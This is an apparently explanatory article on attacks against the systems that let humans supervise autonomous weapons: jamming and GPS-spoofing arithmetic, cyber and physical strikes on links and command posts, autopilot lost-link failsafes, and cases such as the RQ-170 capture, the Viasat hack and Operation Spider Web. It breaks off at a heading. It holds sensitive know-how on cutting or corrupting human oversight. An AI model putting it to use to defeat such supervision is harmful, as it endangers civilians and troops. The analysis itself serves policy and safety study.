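# Attacks on the systems that let humans supervise autonomous weapons

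## What does human supervision of a weapon depend on?

Armed forces supervise many of their newer weapons from a distance. A pilot flies a drone from a vehicle kilometres away, an air-defence crew watches a screen while software tracks incoming missiles, and a soldier follows a loitering munition (a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target) through its camera. In each case, people can redirect or stop the weapon only through equipment. The sensors, links, software, sites and people that make this supervision possible are the weapon's oversight infrastructure. An enemy who cannot shoot the weapon down can instead attack this infrastructure with jamming, false signals, hacking or explosives, and the weapon may then keep operating with nobody able to stop it.

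Suppose a small drone with an explosive charge is diving at a truck. Onboard software steers it, but an operator ten kilometres away can still cancel the strike. A camera in the nose films the truck and the road around it. A transmitter sends the video and the drone's position and status down the return channel, either straight to an antenna on the ground or through a relay. Software at the other end decodes the video and displays it. The operator sees children beside the truck, decides to stop the attack and presses a key. The order travels over the command link, the drone's receiver accepts it, and the flight software turns the drone away. If any of these steps fails or happens too late, the operator cannot protect the children.

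*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists much the same hardware: a link with enough capacity for raw sensor data, sensors and an interface that let the operator see what is happening, and physical controls, such as a joystick or keyboard, for navigation and fire control. The link's capacity limits what the operator can see. Video shows the truck and whoever is standing next to it, while a radar screen shows only a moving symbol, from which the operator can tell that an object of a certain type is there but very little about its surroundings.

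### Autonomous weapons, and where the human stands

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) is one of several recent works to observe that there is no universally accepted test for an autonomous weapon. It says the most cited definition is the one in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which describes a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, gives a very similar definition and explains how such weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radio emissions, and it strikes when the measurements match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon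 will hit, or when, or where. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet the definition, and even a landmine qualifies. The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already chosen.

People usually describe the human's role by its position relative to a loop of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot engage until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, it can engage by itself while a person watches and can veto. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or veto an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the first position roughly to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised" ones. Usage varies. *Warfare* (2026) puts a self-aiming rifle on the loop even though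 a human must pick its target, which would make the rifle semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's scheme. It also treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as one of degree. This view has some merit, because a supervisor whose veto always comes too late is out of the loop in practice.

Orders and procedures can change whether a human is in the loop or on the loop without any change to the weapon's hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Control can also shift away from the human. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting with robotics experts, warned that a software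 upgrade alone might turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

Whether the diving drone is an autonomous weapon depends on whether the operator or the software chose the truck. If the operator chose it and the software only holds the drone on course, the drone has terminal guidance, and the ICRC would not count it as an autonomous weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) calls this kind of thing "last mile" autonomy and separates it from weapons that search wide areas for targets. If the software picked the truck out of the traffic, the drone is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. The distinction matters a good deal in law and policy, but the operator needs almost the same equipment in both cases to stop the strike at the last moment.

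### Control before launch and control during flight

Human control covers more than the veto. Boulanin and colleagues reduce it to two requirements: the users of a weapon must have reasonable certainty about its effects in the place where they use it, and they must exercise their own judgement and intent over the use of force. They sort the practical measures by what each one acts on:

- the weapon, through limits on target types, area of operation, duration and effects, and through fail-safe mechanisms;
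- the environment, through exclusion zones, barriers and warnings that keep civilians away;
- the interaction between human and machine, meaning supervision and the ability to step in.

People can set most of a weapon's limits before launch. A crew might load a target profile that covers only tanks, draw a boundary on the map, and set the munition to shut itself down after twenty minutes. These limits hold without further messages from the crew. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) makes a related distinction between direct control, which includes whether an operator can override the machine, and indirect control, which concerns how far people can trust the machine's performance. US policy relies heavily on indirect control, through design, testing and training.

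Only supervision during flight needs a live link. Jamming the command link does not affect a timer or a list of permitted targets. A boundary on the map is less secure, because it works only if the weapon calculates its position correctly, and many weapons rely on satellite signals that an enemy can imitate.

Limits set before launch may no longer be adequate when circumstances change. In the ICRC's view, whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, over the whole area and period of its use, allowing for foreseeable changes. That judgement gets harder as the area and period grow. Landmines are the extreme case, because nobody can supervise a mine once it is in the ground. Armies therefore relied on fences and warning signs, which Boulanin and colleagues judge to have failed to protect civilians. A treaty banned anti-personnel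 mines in 1997.

A 2017 SIPRI survey cited by the ICRC found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, and another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the decision to a person. According to the ICRC's position paper, almost all autonomous weapons are still supervised in real time by a human operator who can intervene. Many of them sit in one place and fire at missiles or other military objects, usually where there are no civilians. The paper also describes a trend towards mobile, offensive weapons with broader sets of targets. Limits set in advance control these weapons less, so human control depends more on the communication link with the operator.

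### What a supervisor needs

According to the ICRC's 2019 report, an operator on the loop can supervise a weapon effectively only with continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so.

Awareness depends on the half of the chain that carries information to the operator, which consists of the sensors, return channel, decoding software and display. It often depends on other sources too, since some users of loitering munitions follow them through separate surveillance systems. Awareness includes knowing where the weapon is, what mode it is in and which object it is tracking. An operator can have clear video and still lack this knowledge. If the drone has accepted a false navigation signal, the video will be genuine but the marker on the map will be in the wrong place.

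A supervisor also needs a way to send commands to the weapon. The ICRC asks for a permanent communication link to a remote weapon, but physical controls may be enough when the crew is beside it. Supervision over a remote link is much more exposed to attack. A crew can shut down a gun on its own ship with a switch and a few metres of cable, while the operator of a distant drone depends on a radio signal that crosses ground where the enemy may be transmitting too. The weapon must then be physically able to obey. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and the ICRC points out that a sudden interruption can sometimes be more dangerous than waiting. A diving drone needs enough height to pull out of its dive and somewhere harmless to go.

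The time an operator has to act depends on the weapon's speed, the range at which the camera shows useful detail, the delay in each link, and how many other things the operator is watching. Engineers adopted supervisory control in space and in the deep sea partly because delay made direct steering impossible there. But it works best where the operator can predict what the machine and its surroundings will do next, and that is much harder on a battlefield where people are moving about.

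All three conditions depend on infrastructure that many weapons share. Communication satellites carry video and orders beyond the horizon but add delay. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the round trip between the ground and low orbit as milliseconds, and between the ground and geostationary orbit as about 0.24 seconds. An operator who both receives video and sends orders through a geostationary relay incurs the longer delay twice, which adds up to close to half a second. Video encoding, routing on the ground and authorisation add more. Navigation satellites give the drone its position. Radios, servers and displays need electric power, which near a front often comes from generators that need fuel.

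Battle-management software combines the reports of many sensors and lets a small staff direct many weapons. Anduril, which makes one such platform called Lattice, speaks of "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". Command posts hold the people with authority to decide, usually with computers and antennas close by. Control over an attack is often spread along a chain of command, so an operator may have to consult someone at a command post before cancelling a strike. Sharing these systems among many weapons is efficient, but it means that losing a satellite, a software platform or a command post can remove the human veto over every weapon that depends on it, while a broken radio on one drone removes the veto over only that drone.

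### A time budget

Some invented but plausible numbers, purely for illustration, show how tight the timing can be. A drone at 150 km/h covers about 42 metres a second, so it flies its last 500 metres in 12 seconds. Suppose that the link delay, counting video in and order out, comes to 1.5 seconds, and that the operator needs 5 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and act. Then:

spare time = distance ÷ speed − link delay − decision time

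spare time = 12 − 1.5 − 5 = 5.5 seconds

If interference adds 6 seconds to the link delay, for instance because the radios have to keep resending damaged data, the sum becomes 12 − 7.5 − 5 = −0.5 seconds. The veto arrives half a second after the drone has hit the truck. The display kept showing a picture throughout, though an old one. Because the link never broke, any automatic routine that waits for a complete loss of signal would not have started.

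Without interference, the operator can act on anything that comes into view before the drone is about 270 metres from the truck. Interference increases that distance to about 520 metres, which the drone reaches before it begins its final run.

Small changes in the assumptions can remove most or all of the operator's margin. At 300 km/h, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 6 seconds, and the veto comes too late even on a clean link. At the original speed, an operator who needs 10 seconds instead of 5 has half a second left. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes the drone can turn away instantly at any distance. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's action at anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the link and the data it carries.

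*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulated a different task, in which a network of sensors and robotic vehicles detects an intruder, confirms the threat and seeks authorisation to respond. Over 20 runs, the system took an average of 12.2 seconds from first detection to confirm the threat, excluding human deliberation. It required both radar and a radio-frequency sensor to register the intruder, and the radar did so almost 11 seconds after an acoustic sensor first detected it. Fusing the sensor reports took less than a millisecond, so faster processors would have saved almost no time. Removing the requirement for a second sensor might have saved several seconds, but it would have given the human weaker evidence to judge.

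Supervisors have run out of time to intervene even without enemy interference. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the weapon.

### Approval without judgement

Even with a sound link and plenty of time, the operator may not exercise any judgement. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine and assume that its output is correct. In research reviewed by Boulanin and colleagues, operators monitor a system less the more reliable they believe it to be, and the risk of automation bias is high when they handle several systems or tasks at once. The US delegation to the Group of Governmental Experts, the main forum for international talks on autonomous weapons, said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the machine's recommendations exercises little judgement,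 if any (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh). Boulanin and colleagues argue that if approval is a formality, a nominally remote-controlled weapon may in effect be autonomous.

Distrust causes accidents too. Operators who have seen many false alarms may ignore good information or override it without reason. Boulanin and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, as an example. Accidents can also happen when a supervisor who has had nothing to do for hours must suddenly take over. Boulanin and colleagues trace two friendly-fire incidents with US Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003 to this problem. The Patriot commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

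Better displays, regular training and more people all help. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing rule from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one warhead each would therefore need 21 people, whereas Anduril's description of Lattice has a single operator.

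## How can supervision be cut or corrupted?

An attack on the diving drone's oversight infrastructure can harm its operator's supervision in four ways. The operator may lose sight of both the truck and the drone because the screen goes dark. They may lose command because orders no longer get through, even though the video continues. They may lose accurate information because the display is wrong, for instance by putting the drone two kilometres from its real position. Or they may lose exclusive control because an intruder can also give the drone orders. One attack can cause several of these losses, and an attacker may use one to bring about another.

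Research on civilian AI systems uses a similar list. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by staff of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, starts from four conditions that earlier researchers set for effective oversight. The overseer must know enough about the system, have the power to change what it does, stay in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. An operator stops meeting the first condition when the video fails or is false. Exclusive control goes a little further than the power to change what the system does, because an intruder might reverse an operator's order a second after it reaches the drone. The last two conditions concern the person at the screen. An enemy can defeat supervision by threatening an operator's family or planting an agent among the crew, even if every radio works.

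### The means of attack

Oktenli (2026) wrote in *The vulnerability of autonomous warfare systems* that every operation depends on "a link, a signal, a position fix, or a software service", and an adversary has good reason to deny each of them. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* groups such attacks into cyber, kinetic (physical) and electromagnetic. It argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, but that interference has larger consequences once forces depend on AI to see, decide and act. Electromagnetic attack covers both jamming and spoofing, which the table separates because they affect the operator so differently.

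| Means | Sight | Command | Truth | Exclusive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise at the operator's receiver blocks video | Noise at the weapon's receiver blocks orders | Delay can leave an old picture on the screen | No effect |
| Spoofing | No direct effect | Orders arrive, but the weapon may carry them out in the wrong place | False signals shift the weapon's calculated position | False positions can steer the weapon, and false orders work if its receiver accepts them |
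| Cyber operation | Disabled modems, servers or displays stop the video | The same damage stops orders | An intruder alters the data on display | An intruder sends orders that the system treats as valid |
| Physical strike | A destroyed antenna, relay or cable stops the video | The same damage stops orders, as does the operator's death | No direct effect | At risk only if the enemy captures working control equipment |

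Cyber operations can cause all four losses, but only against systems with a weakness the attacker can find and reach. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that Pentagon testers routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities in weapons under development. Programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. According to Schneier on Security's *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems* (2021), a follow-up three years later found some improvement, but the Pentagon was still learning how to write cybersecurity into its contracts.

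An attacker can start with the equipment and people around a weapon rather than the weapon itself. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, warn about the systems on board relay satellites, the simulators in which staff test their plans, and the contractors who build and maintain weapons. They write about nuclear forces, but their warning applies more widely. In 2011 a virus infected the ground cockpits at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada and recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying Predator and Reaper drones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* Recording keystrokes doesn't take control of a drone from its pilot, but the infection put hostile software inside the control station.

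A physical strike on an antenna or relay usually cuts off both the operator's video and the ability to send commands, because the same equipment carries traffic in both directions. A strike on a command post can also kill the people whose permission the operator needs. If a strike kills the operator but the ground equipment survives, the link stays up, so the weapon does not start its lost-signal routine even though no one is watching the video.

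### The arithmetic of jamming

A radio signal spreads out as it travels. At twice the distance, the same power covers four times the area, so an antenna of a given size collects a quarter as much of it. This is the inverse-square law, and it explains why a modest jammer close to a receiver can defeat a friendly transmitter far away. What counts at the transmitting end is the effective radiated power, which JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022) defines as transmitter power multiplied by antenna gain (the degree to which the antenna concentrates the signal in one direction). For a receiver that listens equally well in all directions:

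jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's effective power ÷ operator's effective power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose that the operator is 20 km from the drone, the jammer is 2 km from it, and both transmit with equal effective power. Then:

jamming ÷ signal = 1 × (20 ÷ 2)² = 100

Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 100 is 20 dB. To match the jammer, the operator would need 100 times as much power. JED uses "burn through" for the point at which the wanted signal again exceeds the jamming. But a more powerful transmitter is easier for the enemy to locate.

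The ratio of signal to jamming changes during the flight. Suppose the operator and the jammer are 22 km apart and the drone flies straight from the operator towards the jammer. After 2 km, the operator's signal is 100 times stronger than the jamming. The two are equal at the halfway point, and 1 km short of the jammer, the jamming is 441 times stronger, or about 26 dB. If the jammer is near the target, the command link is weakest when the operator is most likely to need the veto.

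Real links can be easier or harder to jam than this calculation suggests. Hills, trees and buildings weaken signals that travel close to the ground by more than the inverse-square law predicts, while a directional antenna can favour the operator. Some radios cope with jamming far stronger than the signal, and others fail when the jamming is still well below the signal's strength.

Jamming works only on receivers. The textbook *EW 102* explains that to block a drone's video, a jammer's signal must reach the ground station, where the video receiver is. To block orders, it must reach the drone. In the example, the operator is 20 km from the drone and 22 km from the jammer. If the drone also transmits with the same effective power, the ratio of jamming to video at the operator's antenna is (20 ÷ 22)², or about 0.83. The jamming that is 100 times stronger than the orders at the drone is therefore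 slightly weaker than the video at the ground station, and a ridge between the jammer and the ground station might block it altogether. An operator can thus see a strike clearly but be unable to stop it. Losing only the video is less dangerous because the operator can still order the drone to break off.

Satellite navigation is an easier target than either link. Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so the signal from a jammer 2 km away with equal effective power would arrive 100 million times (80 dB) stronger than a satellite's. Jamming also affects receivers other than the intended one. Gaur reports in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* that the crisis in the Middle East in early 2026 brought the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, estimates that GPS spoofing in civil aviation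 rose by 500 per cent between January and August 2024.

### Silence and falsehood

A broken link is usually obvious at both ends. The operator sees a blank screen and can warn nearby troops, and the drone's software can begin its planned response to lost contact. False data gives no such warning. If a false signal has shifted the drone's calculated position by two kilometres, the operator may see a vehicle that looks like the target and a marker well inside the permitted area, and let the attack proceed. The decision is reasonable given the display, but the drone is actually over a village outside that area. In 2003, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory described how easily a stronger signal overwhelms GPS, then called feeding a receiver fake signals "more pernicious", in a passage quoted by The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*.

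In a public test on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, a University of Texas team sent false GPS signals from a hilltop to a small civilian drone hovering about 60 feet above the ground, some 620 metres away. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the drone's navigation system calculated that it was climbing when it was not, so the autopilot flew it downwards. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that a drone can be taken over with false GPS signals.

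The result is limited because the drone relied on unencrypted civilian signals, the team owned it, and their control was brief. Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer it precisely. They also judged a sophisticated spoofer to be orders of magnitude harder to build than a jammer, though it can leave no obvious sign of an attack. A competent enemy may therefore jam when cutting the signal is enough, and spoof only when keeping the operator falsely confident is worth the extra effort.

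False information can also enter through the sensor, even when every link is intact. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) describe experiments in which slight changes to an image made recognition software mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. A person would still have seen a bus in the altered picture, so an operator could catch such an error from full video, but not from the software's chosen symbol alone.

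Someone who supervises many weapons at once works mostly from such symbols and from summaries. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which is about cybersecurity staff and AI agents, argues that an attacker who shapes what people see, and when, may influence the outcome without directly defeating any technical control. It adds that a concise, well-written summary can hide uncertainty or missing evidence. The same could happen on a battle-management screen, although the paper gives no military example.

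Losing the link is sometimes worse than receiving false information. No planned response helps if the link fails one second before impact, whereas an operator who compares the video with the map may notice that a road is missing and realise that the position is false. Corruption does most damage when the operator has only one source of information and no reason to doubt it. Greater autonomy may also make attacks on position data more valuable. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that as weapons become more autonomous, they need less from the communications link but more precise and more frequent navigation data. An enemy who can achieve little by jamming the command link would then have more to gain from falsifying the weapon's position.

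### Documented cases

Public sources describe many attacks on military communications and drones, but none of the cases below is a documented attack on the supervision of an autonomous weapon. They show how this kind of infrastructure fails, and they involve a surveillance drone, a communications network and weapons that people mostly fly by remote control.

In December 2011, Iran showed on television a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth drone that had been flying for the CIA. It carried no weapons, according to Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack*. An Iranian engineer, speaking anonymously to The Christian Science Monitor, said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions. By this account, the drone landed in Iran while its navigation system showed it at its home base in Afghanistan.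 A difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places supposedly caused the damage to its underside.

If the engineer told the truth, the attack first cut the drone off from its operators' commands and then fed it false positions. This would have exploited the drone's own safety response, which was to fly home when it lost contact. To do that, the drone needed to know where home was in relation to its own position, and the false positions would have corrupted that information.

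Many specialists did not believe the story. A senior US official told Fox News that it was "ludicrous", and the legal scholar Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, also doubted it. Experts interviewed by The Christian Science Monitor questioned whether Iranian air defences could find a stealth aircraft, and whether Iran could imitate the encrypted signals that military GPS receivers use. Most thought the drone had more likely malfunctioned and glided to a rough landing. American engineers objected that this type of aircraft navigates mainly by inertial sensors, which measure its motion and need no radio signal.

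However, US officials did not explain how a malfunctioning drone had come down nearly whole. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civilian ones, if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on them. Shepard and colleagues report that conjecture but still call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". Iran certainly captured the drone, but the spoofing account rests on the word of one anonymous Iranian engineer, whose government had good reason to boast, and American officials had their own reasons to deny it.

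A commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guard later claimed that his forces had taken control of seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq, and the Fars news agency published what it said was footage from one of them, according to Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019). There is much better evidence for a more limited intrusion. In 2008 the US military discovered that insurgents in Iraq were watching unencrypted video from its drones, though they could not fly the aircraft. Bellingcat estimates that encrypting the whole Predator and Reaper fleet took until 2014.

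On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker cut off tens of thousands of customers of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, hostile traffic from modems in Ukraine began to crowd out legitimate users shortly after 03:00 UTC. Over 45 minutes from about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network and did not return. The attacker had entered through a badly configured remote-access system, reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems, and sent the modems valid management commands that overwrote essential data in their memory.

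The Viasat attack knocked most of the previously active modems in Ukraine offline. In Germany, operators lost remote access to more than 5,800 wind turbines, according to The Stack's *Viasat attack caused by misconfigured VPN*. Viasat found no sign that the satellite itself was damaged. The attacker first gained control of modems that only Viasat was supposed to control, then used that control to take them offline.

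The military effect is less clear. The Stack says that KA-SAT also connected Ukrainian military and police units, while Viasat says that the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly. These statements can both be true if those units used the consumer part of the network, which other firms ran and sold. Neither source shows that any operator lost contact with a weapon.

Accounts of the software also differ. Viasat found no evidence that the modems' software was tampered with, whereas Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack* reports that the security firm SentinelOne found the attacker used a data-wiping program, AcidRain. SentinelOne judged with medium confidence that AcidRain resembled earlier malware that the FBI had attributed to Russia. Aerospace America notes that much of what people know or theorise about the attack comes from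 three investigations, one of them Viasat's own. All three reached the same conclusion about how the attacker got in.

Since 2024, Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has attacked Ukrainian drone teams well behind the front. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, one unnamed Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. The article does not say how many of the operators died. As reported, the attacks removed both people who supervise drones and the equipment they use to do it. Operators may take longer to replace than antennas, which may arrive within days, because new operators need training.

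**The Starshield speed limit, October and November 2026.** Supervision can also fail because a supplier changes the service. Starshield is a satellite service that the American company SpaceX sells to governments, and Ukrainian forces use it to connect drones. Boserup's *Who Decides Whether Ukraine's Drones Can Fly?* recounts news reports that, by 16 October, Ukrainian officials were describing a connection that worked only up to about 160 km/h. They said the limit complicated strike missions and slowed the drones that intercept Russian Shahed attack drones. Ukraine reported normal speeds again on 24 October, but on 12 November President Zelensky said that a limit of 161 km/h was back in force. The drone diving at the truck would have kept such a connection at 150 km/h, but at 300 km/h it would have lost both its video and its operator's veto, even with no enemy transmitter involved. News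 organisations disagree about who authorised the restriction, and public evidence does not show how many missions failed because of it.

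## What does a weapon do when it loses contact?

When a drone loses its satellite connection, its design and the instructions its crew programmed before launch determine whether it circles, turns for home, crashes or continues to its target. Losing the link does not give a weapon new abilities, so software that could not choose targets before still cannot. A drone that a pilot steers entirely by hand will probably crash. An autonomous weapon was already choosing targets while the link worked, so losing the link only removes the supervisor's ability to veto those choices.

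Some weapons operate without a data link. *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, explains that a loitering munition needs a data link only if an operator guides it by camera, and not if it flies to fixed coordinates. The worrying design is a weapon that waits for human approval while the link works but has been programmed beforehand to engage targets by itself when the link fails.

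Armed forces seldom publish the rules their weapons follow after losing contact. But the manuals for open-source autopilots are public, and Ukraine used one of these programs, ArduPilot, to attack Russian bomber bases in June 2025. The manuals show how the software responds to a lost link, though not which settings an army chooses.

### Deciding that contact is lost

Radio links often drop out briefly, so an autopilot needs a timeout, the period of silence that triggers a response. The drone and its ground station usually exchange short status messages called heartbeats. According to the *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* for MAVLink, a message format for drones, equipment on radio links typically sends one heartbeat a second and treats the other side as disconnected after four or five fail to arrive.

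ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, the manual page for fixed-wing aircraft, describes a two-stage response to lost contact. After a short timeout, the aircraft by default flies in a circle, partly because turning may help its antenna pick up the signal again. If contact is still lost after a longer timeout, the aircraft by default returns to its launch point. If contact resumes after the return has begun, the aircraft does not automatically go back to its mission, and the operator has to switch it out of return mode.

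Suppose that a drone flies at 150 km/h and has a single timeout of 30 seconds:

distance before any response = 41.7 metres a second × 30 seconds = 1,250 metres

After losing its link, the drone flies 1.25 km before its lost-link routine starts, and nobody can stop it during that time. The final 500-metre run lasts only 12 seconds, so a drone that loses its link there hits the truck before the routine starts. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from the manual of a tactical drone, gives a default timeout of 60 seconds, long enough to fly 2.5 km at the same speed.

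A shorter timeout reduces that distance but abandons more missions. *DesCert* (2022), a paper on certifying flight software, uses a strict rule as an example. After three seconds without a heartbeat, the drone flies to a preset rally point, circles and tries for five seconds to re-establish contact. If that fails, it goes home. It also goes home after the third loss of contact, because the link is then assumed to be unreliable. Three hills that each block the signal for four seconds could therefore end a mission.

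PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, the manual page for another open-source autopilot, describes two delays after contact is lost. The first, the timeout for manual control, must be short because the vehicle keeps following the last command it received until the timeout expires, and that command might have been a hard turn. The vehicle then holds its position before doing anything drastic, and operators can lengthen this second delay for long flights with patchy reception. An aircraft that is holding is still unsupervised, but it is not getting closer to the target.

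A timeout doesn't help if the drone fails to register that it has lost contact. ArduPilot's simplest ground-station setting checks only whether heartbeats are reaching the aircraft. If jamming blocks the video but lets commands through, the aircraft registers normal contact even though the operator sees nothing. A different setting also triggers the lost-contact response when the drone's radio reports that the ground station is receiving nothing. The autopilot can also miss a lost signal because some receivers respond to the loss by sending it preset control values, which it cannot distinguish from a pilot's commands.

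### The main lost-link behaviours

| Behaviour | Human decision that survives | What the owner loses | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or drift | The decision to launch | The weapon and the mission; the enemy may recover the wreck | A live warhead comes down on whoever is below |
| Return | The rule that no strike goes ahead without contact | The mission, and perhaps the secrecy of the launch site | The warhead flies back over friendly troops, or to the wrong place if its position is false |
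| Loiter and retry | The decision to strike stays open | Fuel, time and surprise | Little at first, but another behaviour must follow when fuel runs low |
| Self-destruct or disarm | The rule that no strike goes ahead without contact | The weapon, or at least the mission | Blast or debris below; a failed mechanism leaves a live warhead |
| Finish the attack | The choice of target, but not the veto | Little, unless the target has moved or was wrong | Civilians or friendly troops who have arrived since the last look |
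| Search for new targets | The target profile, area and period | Control over which object the weapon hits | Anything that matches the profile, including civilian and friendly objects |

A designer can combine several of these responses. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) proposes a sequence for civilian drones. The drone hovers if the outage is temporary, returns if communication is gone for good, and makes an emergency landing if it can no longer navigate either. As a last resort, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. This order suits a parcel carrier over a city, but a munition that lands safely behind enemy lines gives the enemy an intact warhead.

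A weapon that can no longer determine its position can drift a long way if nobody corrects its course. On 25 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone carrying explosives hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that other drones came down in Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours, and that officials and analysts suspected Russian jamming or spoofing of satellite navigation. Nobody has shown that the drones lost a command link, or that they had one.

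Nobody was hurt at Auvere, but the incidents continued. Latvia's defence minister and prime minister resigned after more drones entered the country's airspace in May, according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). Lithuania's foreign minister accused Russia of redirecting the drones deliberately, whereas Western officials had described the March cases as accidents. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported at least four more stray drones on a single night in November. One of the alerts that night covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people.

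A weapon programmed to return home when it loses contact can go wrong even without enemy interference. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) searched online discussions of drones that had flown away from their owners and found that the "return to home" setting was the most common cause. Hobbyists' posts are weak evidence of how often this happens. The risk is greater with a weapon because its crew is usually at the place it returns to.

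A weapon that loses contact keeps the most options open if it loiters. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) describes time to decide when and what to strike as the defining advantage of these weapons, and circling preserves some of that time in case the link comes back. When fuel runs low, some loitering munitions can fly back for recovery, while others can only destroy themselves.

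In PX4's manual, "disarm" means stopping the motors, which on a weapon would drop the warhead without making it safe. A weapon therefore needs a separate mechanism that prevents the warhead from exploding and works without a radio order.

The June 2025 attack on the bomber bases, which Ukraine called Spider Web, is the best-known example of drones continuing without contact. The Security Service of Ukraine, which ran the attack, says in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that some drones switched to a pre-planned route "using AI" after losing signal, and that the warhead went off automatically when it touched the target. Chatham House says in *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) that ArduPilot kept the drones on course when pilots temporarily lost signal.

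The drones that lost signal could have continued their attacks without sophisticated AI. ArduPilot's fixed-wing manual includes an ordinary setting that tells an aircraft on an automatic route to continue after losing contact. Winberg points out in *We have the technology* that the released footage showed pre-planned, GPS-assisted routes and human pilots steering drones into aircraft, rather than software choosing targets. The published evidence favours the view that people chose each bomber, in which case the drones that lost signal were finishing a human's attack. But it does not cover every drone, and any that used software to choose among the parked aircraft were autonomous weapons for their last seconds.

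A weapon that searches for new targets after losing contact preserves the least of the human's decision. The Israeli Harpy is designed to hunt for radars whether or not it has a link. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* says it can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles, and compares such weapons to airborne mines. It is less clear what the software in other munitions will do. According to an article published by the ICRC (2023), most manufacturers say that an operator controls the use of force, but some also hint that their weapons could attack without one. A UN panel appeared to classify the Kargu-2, a loitering munition used in Libya in 2020, as a lethal autonomous weapon.

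### When the scene has changed

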